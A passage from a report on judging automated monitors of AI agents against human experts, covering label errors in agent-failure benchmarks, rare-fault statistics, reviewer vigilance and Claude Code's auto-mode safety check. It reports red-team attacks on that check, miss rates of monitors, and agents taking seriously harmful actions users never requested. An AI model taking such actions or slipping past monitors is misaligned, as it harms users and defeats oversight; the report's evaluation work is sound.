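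Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of these cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In seven of the 14, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive error. In five, it was hard to blame a single agent. For example, one agent told another to click a button that did not exist, and the other clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

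If the seven labels without a clear error are wrong, a perfect tool would score at most 22 out of 29, or 76 percent. Doubtful labels can also change which tool appears better, as in the results for two models that are now old:

| | 15 clear cases | 14 uncertain cases | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% | 31% |

GPT-5 did better on the clear cases but worse overall. These differences amount to one or two cases, so they may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues also found the problem by comparing models' answers with the labels. They may have been more likely to doubt a label when the models' answers contradicted it, which would lower the models' scores on the uncertain cases.

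On one part of the dataset, GPT-4o originally found the correct step 6 percent of the time. Just numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidance raised this to 24 percent. So part of the original low score came from unfamiliarity with the annotators' conventions or trouble counting steps, rather than poor diagnosis.

A later benchmark, TraceElephant, was labelled using a similar three-round procedure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems. Three annotators with at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems labelled the failures independently and marked the cases they were unsure about. They then discussed those cases until they agreed, and finally checked some of one another's labels.

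Before discussion, the annotators' agreement by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha requires cases that at least two people labelled, but the paper describes the annotators as dividing the failures evenly, so these figures may come from only some of the cases. The final labels were unanimous, but so were those in Who&When, and Ma and colleagues still doubted nearly half of the Who&When labels they reviewed.

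The two benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 12. In Who&When the decisive error is step 10, because correcting it would have led to success, while in TraceElephant it is step 12, because the system could still have recovered until then. A tool that answers "step 10" is therefore right on the first benchmark and wrong on the second. Hiring more experts would not settle this, because a developer who wants to improve the first agent needs to know about step 10, while one who wants to improve the checks needs to know about step 12.

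More experts can't make up for missing information either. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they were given to read. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably traced from such logs. On their own benchmark, an AI investigator found the step that caused the failure 17 percent of the time without the missing information and 30 percent of the time with it.

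### TASTE and the human agreement ceiling

Some things experts judge, such as the value of a research proposal, have no outcome to check for years, if ever. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by a Claude model, with four scoring each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

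The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal preferred by one researcher, who was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

Baig and colleagues estimated the 77 percent figure without having anyone take the test. They calculated how often a person's preference matched the one implied by the scores of other researchers, who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with that person. They left out ties, which may raise the human figure, since a model must choose even when a pair is hard. But they think the estimate is slightly low overall, because researchers use the five-point scale differently.

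The human agreement ceiling, 77 percent here, is the score another expert would be expected to get, and a better judge could beat it. Suppose every pair has a right answer and all the researchers are equally accurate, with independent errors. Agreement of 77 percent then implies that each is right about 87 percent of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect tool would therefore agree with a researcher's judgments about 87 percent of the time.

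If the researchers share mistakes, their true accuracy could be lower than 87 percent. If the judgments are a matter of taste, with no right answer, the 77 percent measures how much the researchers' tastes agree. A tool that scored 80 percent might evaluate research better than they do, or it might only be good at predicting what these ten people like.

The result for Fable 5 is also uncertain. With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, and probably more because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them guessed independently, the best score would be about 60 percent on average. But there is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning effort, and from 46 to 58 percent when it rated proposals one at a time.

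The other 18 models, released between about October 2025 and mid-2026, all scored within two standard deviations of 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. This suggests that general progress in AI over that period did little to improve scores on the test. The scores don't show whether the models judge proposals badly or just differently from these researchers. One known difference is that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, even though their instructions warn against this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

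The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on *TASTE*, the LessWrong post about the benchmark, doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

TasteVal avoided this problem because Jaffe and Sherburn scored each person and model by the results of the experiments that person or model designed. The best model beat the best experts on TasteVal. The two benchmarks' results do not conflict, because designing experiments and comparing proposals are different skills.

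### Answer keys from one reviewer

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They work for Lumivate, the firm behind the agent. The system has a built-in language model judge that scores each conversation and an automatic gate that decides whether it counts as a failure. In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, such as orders placed without clear confirmation, and the gate caught two (22 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 55 percent). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate caught none of the 23 defects that a single analyst had confirmed.

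Most of the failure came from how the company had connected the parts, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a language model cannot detect such problems. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate failed none of them. Most of the notes described trouble with order confirmation or the shopping cart. The judge filed nearly all of these under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category.

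The notes do not show that the judge was accurate either. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations; one found defects in 15 (19 percent) and the other in 9 (11 percent). The judge flagged possible bugs in 57 percent of the conversations it read. Unless the two sets of conversations were very different, either many of the judge's notes were false alarms or the annotators missed many defects.

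One annotator flagged nine conversations as defective and the other flagged 15, with eight in common. The second annotator would have had seven false alarms if the first had supplied the answer key, and the first would have had a hit rate of only 53 percent if the second had supplied it. According to Zhang, Wang and Lei, seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed.

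They argue that errors in the single analyst's labels can only widen the gap between people and the gate. This is true of defects that both the analyst and the gate missed, but not of normal conversations that the analyst marked as defective, because the gate is then counted as missing a defect that doesn't exist. In another batch, only 85 of 147 suspected problems were confirmed after a separate attempt to refute each one. An analyst working without such a check might report quite a few defects that aren't real.

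A comparison between people and a model can also depend on one person's labels. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, compared GPT-4o with human annotators at Airbnb. Both checked AI-written summaries of 522 customer support cases, and an expert auditor's labels were treated as correct. The annotators' answer was the majority of three passes. The model agreed with the auditor more often on most measures and worked about 15 times faster.

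Very few summaries were faulty, however. The published rates fit these counts:

| Fault, according to the auditor | Faulty summaries | Found by GPT-4o | Found by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's problem missing | 27 | 16 | 17 |
| Support agent's commitment missing | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Inaccurate statement | 22 | 16 | 10 |

The annotators found slightly more of the missing problems than the model did. On commitments, the model led by three summaries, and both agreed with the auditor 96.5 percent of the time. Someone who passed every summary without reading it would have agreed with the auditor about 97 percent of the time.

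The model's clearest advantage on missing problems was that it raised one false alarm, compared with nine for the annotators. But these were false alarms only if the auditor was right. A second expert could have reviewed all ten in a day. If several of the annotators' nine had been real faults, the annotators would have done better than the model on this measure.

The rules may also have favoured the model. Wu and colleagues write that people and the model followed the same guidelines, but the model's published instructions list things that do not count as a commitment, such as a promise the agent had already kept during the conversation, and the annotators' published guidelines have no such list. If the auditor applied the model's version, some annotators would have lost points for following their own guidelines.

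### Correcting the number of faults

Sometimes an evaluator needs to know only how many cases are faulty, not which ones. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem, which arises in medical screening. If a tool has hit rate H and false alarm rate F, and a share π of cases are faulty, the share it flags is πH + (1 − π)F. Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

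The expert in the 1,000-log example flagged 6.5 percent of the logs, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2 percent, which is the true base rate. This corrects the count of faulty logs, but it cannot correct the answer key because it does not identify which 20 logs are faulty.

When faults are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the evaluator believed the rate was 4 percent instead of 5, the estimate would be 3.3 percent, and at 6 percent it would be 0.7 percent. When the hit rate is barely higher than the false alarm rate, the denominator is close to zero and tiny errors in either rate produce absurd estimates. If the evaluator measured both rates against a flawed answer key, the key's errors also carry over into the estimate.

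Lumivate's gate shows a more basic failure. It flagged nothing in the batch with 23 confirmed defects, so the formula gives zero, or a negative number if the false alarm rate is above zero. The gate had no way to respond to most of these defects, so the lack of flags doesn't indicate how common they were. A lack of flags can be informative when the hit rate is known. If a tool reliably catches 20 percent of faulty conversations and flags none out of 100, probably fewer than 15 percent are faulty.

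Zhang, Wang and Lei also consider a gate that flags 10 percent of conversations. With a hit rate of 18 to 22 percent and a false alarm rate of up to 5 percent, the true fault rate would be between 29 and 56 percent. They present this only as an illustration, because they had not measured the false alarm rate. Their hit rate also counts recurring problems rather than conversations. A gate can catch a problem once and miss it in 20 other conversations, so the hit rate per problem may be very different from the hit rate per conversation.

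### Several experts and adjudication

The most direct way to improve an answer key is to have several experts label every case independently and use the majority answer. If three experts are each right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94 percent of the time, so a perfect tool would score 94 percent instead of 85. The improvement is small if all three experts overlook the same faults. Labeling 200 logs at $50 each, plus $10,000 of training per expert, costs $20,000 with one expert and $60,000 with three.

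Independent labels also help an evaluator estimate how many faults everyone missed. Lumivate's two annotators found 15 and 9 defects, with 8 in common, so together they found 16. The first annotator found 8 of the second's 9, which suggests a hit rate of 89 percent and a total of about 15 / 0.89, or 17 defects. The true total is probably higher than 17, because both annotators tend to notice the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones.

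Adjudication costs less because another expert reviews only the cases on which the tool and the original expert disagree, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. If the expert is 85 percent accurate, the tool is 95 percent accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 37 of 200 logs, which cost $1,850 to review at $50 each. Only one or two shared errors would remain. Many more would remain if the expert and tool tend to make the same mistakes, because nobody reviews the cases on which they agree. Checking a random 30 of the agreed cases would cost another $1,500. If all 30 are correct, fewer than about 10 percent of the agreed cases are likely to be wrong.

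Discussion is a less certain remedy. In TASTE, researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their discussion 53 percent of the time before they talked and 49 percent afterwards. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, but this could be chance, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Baig and colleagues got a more reliable key mainly by discarding preferences that were weak or close. Producing the key took about 90 hours of researchers' time, nearly an hour for each pair they kept. Discarding preferences also made the test easier than real work, in which a reviewer cannot discard the difficult proposals.

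### Planted faults

An evaluator who plants a fault in a log knows the answer without asking an expert. Auditing games use the same idea. Planting faults takes skilled work, but the evaluator can reuse them to test many tools as long as they stay secret.

The answer key can still be wrong. Logs without a planted fault may contain real faults, and a tool's correct detection of one is then scored as a false alarm. An agent may also recover from the planted fault and fail later for another reason. The evaluator therefore has to check the final logs, and an expert should review at least some of the tool's unexpected flags.

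A more serious objection is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. The person who plants a fault usually chooses one cause and one place for it. Nine of the 29 Who&When cases that Ma and colleagues reviewed had several attempts and possibly several decisive errors. A tool good at finding one odd step could do very well on planted faults and badly on failures like these. Planted faults, like simulator exercises, also leave out the kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

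The evaluator can compare the tool's results with a small set of confirmed real faults. If the tool finds 18 of 20 planted faults but only 5 of 10 real ones, the planted faults are probably too easy. With so few real faults, a smaller difference would be hard to detect. The evaluator can also mix planted and real faults and ask an expert to tell them apart. If the expert can, the tool might be able to as well, and it could be detecting signs of the planting rather than the fault.

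### Checking a diagnosis by intervention

An evaluator can also test a diagnosis by changing the suspected cause. Cloudflare's engineers did this when they replaced the oversized file, and traffic recovered. For AI agents, Ma and colleagues built a system that edits the suspected step, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the agents from there. A successful rerun supports the diagnosis, but if the run still fails even though the agents followed the edit, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

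On two sets of failed tasks, this method confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of the diagnoses and turned 18 to 28 percent of failed attempts into successes. The remaining diagnoses were neither confirmed nor refuted, partly because the system could change agents' plans and instructions but could not give an agent an ability it lacked, such as searching within a web page.

A successful rerun can also be luck, because AI agents behave differently from run to run. If the agent would succeed one time in four without the edit, a single success with it proves little. The evaluator should repeat the run several times with and without the edit, which takes more computing but little of an expert's time. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same run, so an answer key built this way should accept any diagnosis that leads to a repair.

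Chen and colleagues tried a shorter version, in which an AI investigator changes the suspected step and watches only the next three steps. Its accuracy at finding the labelled step rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. They stopped after three steps because longer runs add random variation, and because many failures came from design flaws that no single correction would fix. For those failures, a rerun can show that the agent stopped making the mistake, but an expert still has to judge whether the mistake caused the failure.

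## When matching an expert justifies relying on a tool

A company that has compared a tool with an expert, using a sound answer key, still has to decide what to do with the tool. The usual argument for letting it take over some of the monitoring goes like this:

1. The tool scores at least as well as the expert.
2. The expert represents the people who would otherwise do the work.
3. The test cases represent the cases the tool will meet in use.
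4. The score captures what matters, including the severity of faults, delay and wasted reviews.
5. Therefore the tool may replace or reduce human monitoring.

Even showing that a tool matches an expert's score is difficult, because failing to find a difference does not show that the scores are equal. Suppose an expert catches 80 of 100 faults and a tool catches 76 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from the tool being 15 percentage points worse to 7 points better. If the two are equally good, showing that the tool is at most 5 points worse would take about 1,000 faults each, or fewer if both judge the same faults.

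### The expert in the test and the expert at work

Experts are usually rested when they take a test, and they know they are being scored. The same people may do worse on a night shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for fractures in 20 bone X-rays after a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. They were less accurate after the night shift and took 36 seconds per case instead of 25.

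The gap seems smaller in ordinary practice. Aquino and colleagues also report that the rate of major discrepancies in X-ray, ultrasound and CT readings was 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, it rose from 0.15 to 0.23 percent. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) describes a hospital where senior doctors corrected no more emergency reports at night than by day, though its radiologists handled fewer reports per hour at night and had 24 hours of rest beforehand. These rates count only errors that a colleague later noticed, but they give little reason to assume a large drop in accuracy on every night shift.

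A test can also make experts look worse than they are if it takes away their usual tools or colleagues. Cloudflare's engineers diagnosed their outage together, so a tool that does better than one of them working alone may still do worse than the team.

### Attention when faults are rare

In most tests, faults are far more common than in real monitoring. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of the mammograms showed cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

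The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20 percent, against 27 in the laboratory), so they were probably more cautious about reporting cancer there. By the formula for d′, caution alone would have raised their misses from 12 to about 17 percent. The rest of the increase could be due to less thorough searching, or to chance, since there were only 50 cancers. The two settings differed in other ways too, though Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. A tool that missed 20 percent of these cancers in both settings would have missed more than the radiologists did in the laboratory and fewer than they did in the clinic.

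Long sessions seem to do less harm than the rarity of cancers, at least in mammogram reading. Mackworth's participants got worse after half an hour, but Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no such decline among 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts caught the same share of cancers throughout runs of up to 200 cases, and they recalled fewer women for further tests as the run continued. They set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, which an engineer watching a live system often can't do.

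Adding more people does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When one image in ten showed such a cell, individual students missed 51 percent of those images, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Showing people more cancerous cells in feedback is a more promising remedy. On a crowdsourcing platform where 20 percent of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells, the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20 to 50 percent. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of their work.

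People who check AI agents also miss many errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers use a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

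Participants caught 12 of 24 faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With so few cases this is weak evidence, but it suggests that seeing the agent fail keeps people alert only briefly. Skill also mattered, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the faults they faced and the six beginners fixed 17 percent.

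A better display may not stop people from accepting an agent's wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a display that listed an agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Participants judged 77 percent of the agent's answers correctly with this display and 73 percent with the ordinary one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

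Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most evidence on oversight comes from artificial checking tasks like these. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI study assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their feedback had any effect, problems that an expert doesn't face in a test lasting one afternoon.

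### The price of vigilance

An employer could try paying people to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed what this would cost. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports their conclusion that the required pay rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort and always reveals the AI's error if there is one. The employer pays R dollars for each correct result, and the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who approves everything earns R with probability 1 − p, while one who checks earns R every time. Checking therefore gains the reviewer p × R on average, so it is worth the effort only if

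R ≥ 5/p

The employer has to pay $50 per result if the AI is wrong one time in ten, and $5,000 if it is wrong one time in 1,000. Nearly all of that $5,000 is for results that the AI got right without help. According to Wharton, a rational employer may respond by delaying the better AI, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The problem is smaller when an AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people know where to look.

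Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the required pay grows without limit under any rule that depends only on accuracy. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If one result in 20 contains a planted error, a $100 bonus makes each check worth $5 to the reviewer, however rare the AI's own errors are. The employer pays about $5 per result.

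Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. The model also assumes that people care only about money and effort, though many professionals would check carefully for other reasons. Still, airports already add images of mock weapons to the bag scans that screeners inspect, so the method is practical.

### From the test to the real stream

When faults are rare, a tool's flags also have to be interpreted differently. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 logs with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

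| | Half the logs are faulty | One log in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logs | 50,000 | 100 |
| Faults flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 4% |

The tool is equally good in both columns. With base rate π, hit rate H and false alarm rate F, the share of flags that are correct is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

A tool can do very well on a test in which half the cases are faulty and still overwhelm its users with false alarms in practice. The person who reviews its flags may also start to dismiss them, because 96 percent of the cases they see are normal.

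If one log in 1,000 is faulty, the tool's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09 percent for half its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes more than 3,000 normal logs with no false alarms. A test with 100 normal logs can't distinguish such a tool from one with a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

Serious faults may be even rarer. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 runs, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered an alert of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests. This alert rate excludes any faults that the monitor missed.

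The real stream also contains faults that were not in the test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because agents choose their own steps. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures of OpenAI's models appear only once people use the models.

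A tool that outperforms an expert on familiar faults can do worse than the expert when new kinds of fault occur. Suppose the tool catches 90 percent of familiar faults and 30 percent of new ones, while the expert catches 80 and 60 percent. On a test with only familiar faults, the tool scores 10 points higher. If a third of real faults are new, the tool catches 70 percent overall and the expert about 73 percent.

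Tools change after the test as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check decides whether to allow riskier actions. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check with simulated harmful actions, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The update was an improvement overall, but a company that relied on the old version to stop a particular kind of attack would need to test the new one.

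An evaluator can keep testing after deployment by planting known faults in the live data, as Evans and colleagues suggest for radiology. This would show whether the tool's hit rate has dropped since a release.

### What the score leaves out

Two tools with the same accuracy can have very different consequences. Suppose each reads 1,000 logs, of which 20 are faulty. A missed fault costs the company $5,000 and a wasted review costs $50.

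| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| False alarms | 38 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Cost of missed faults | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of wasted reviews | $1,900 | $1,200 |

Tool A looks much better, but whether it is depends on which faults it misses. If one of its two misses is the deletion of a customer database, which costs $500,000, and Tool B catches it, Tool B is cheaper overall. Timing also matters, because flagging the deletion an hour later counts as a hit in most tests, even though the data may be gone by then.

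Anthropic had to weigh misses against false alarms when it designed Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a fast filter followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 actions from real use and missed 6.6 percent of a set of dangerous actions. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

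If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the filter alone would stop about one more dangerous action than the two stages together, but it would also wrongly block about 800 more safe ones. Anthropic chose the two stages. A wrong block does fairly little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But a company whose agents can delete customer data might reasonably prefer the filter alone. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent.

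### Replacing an expert, assisting one or adding a check

Replacing an expert needs the most evidence, because all the premises have to hold and the company loses whatever else the expert was doing. Human reviewers sometimes find kinds of faults that the tool cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme, where local agencies try to keep payment errors below a target. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target with AI-only review and 27 with AI and ordinary review combined. When it flagged 60 percent of those errors, the numbers were 17 and 25. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about human reviewers.

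A company that replaces its experts also loses its fallback. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people must still do themselves to keep their skill. If φ is the skill they gain from handling an AI failure, π is the AI's failure rate and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades, the minimum share of cases is

γ / (φπ + γ)

When φπ equals γ, people have to handle half the cases. If the AI then becomes ten times more reliable, they have to handle 91 percent, which would cancel most of the savings. This assumes people learn less from confirming a correct answer than from dealing with a failure. Practice on planted faults might maintain their skill more cheaply.

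Using a tool to assist experts requires evidence of how well they perform with it, as in the Swedish mammography trial. A tool that scores below the expert can still help if it catches faults the expert misses. A tool may also add little despite outscoring the expert if its suggestions help mainly when it is right, as in the study by Xu and colleagues.

A company that adds a check where nobody was looking does not need an expert baseline. It needs to know only whether the faults found are worth the cost of reviewing the flags. In the example with one faulty log in 1,000, reviewing 2,088 flags at $50 each costs $104,400, or $1,160 for each of the 90 faults found. That is well worth paying if a fault costs $5,000, even though 96 percent of the flags are wrong. OpenAI's monitor seems to have been useful in this way. According to IT Brief UK, it flagged every incident that employees had reported,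 and others they had not.

Once a tool is in place, the people who were looking for faults may stop. Suppose engineers catch 30 percent of faults and a new tool independently catches 20 percent. Together they catch 44 percent. If the engineers then relax and catch only 5 percent, the total falls to 24 percent, which is less than the engineers caught alone. An evaluator should therefore measure what people do after the tool is introduced, even if the company meant it only as an additional check.

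### When the alternative is poor monitoring

The tool only has to do better than the monitoring that would really take place, not match an expert at their best. This is a good reply even to a sceptic who disputes every premise of the argument.

Anthropic's study of auto mode is the clearest example. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve actions one by one, and they approved 97 percent of the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software put a clearly dangerous command in place of the one in an approval request. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

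The testers would also have added very little to the automated check. They blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

This is a company's study of its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. People who know what they asked for may also be better at spotting an action they did not want. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

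Data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm.

The reply to the sceptic is therefore strong for routine approvals by busy users, but much weaker where people review carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

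Poor monitoring may also result from a badly designed job. The same users who rejected 3 percent of individual requests rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude asked them to approve. A company that asked for fewer, more important decisions might get much better monitoring from the same people, and a fair comparison would include that option. Otherwise, a company could neglect its monitoring and then justify almost any tool by comparing it with the poor result.
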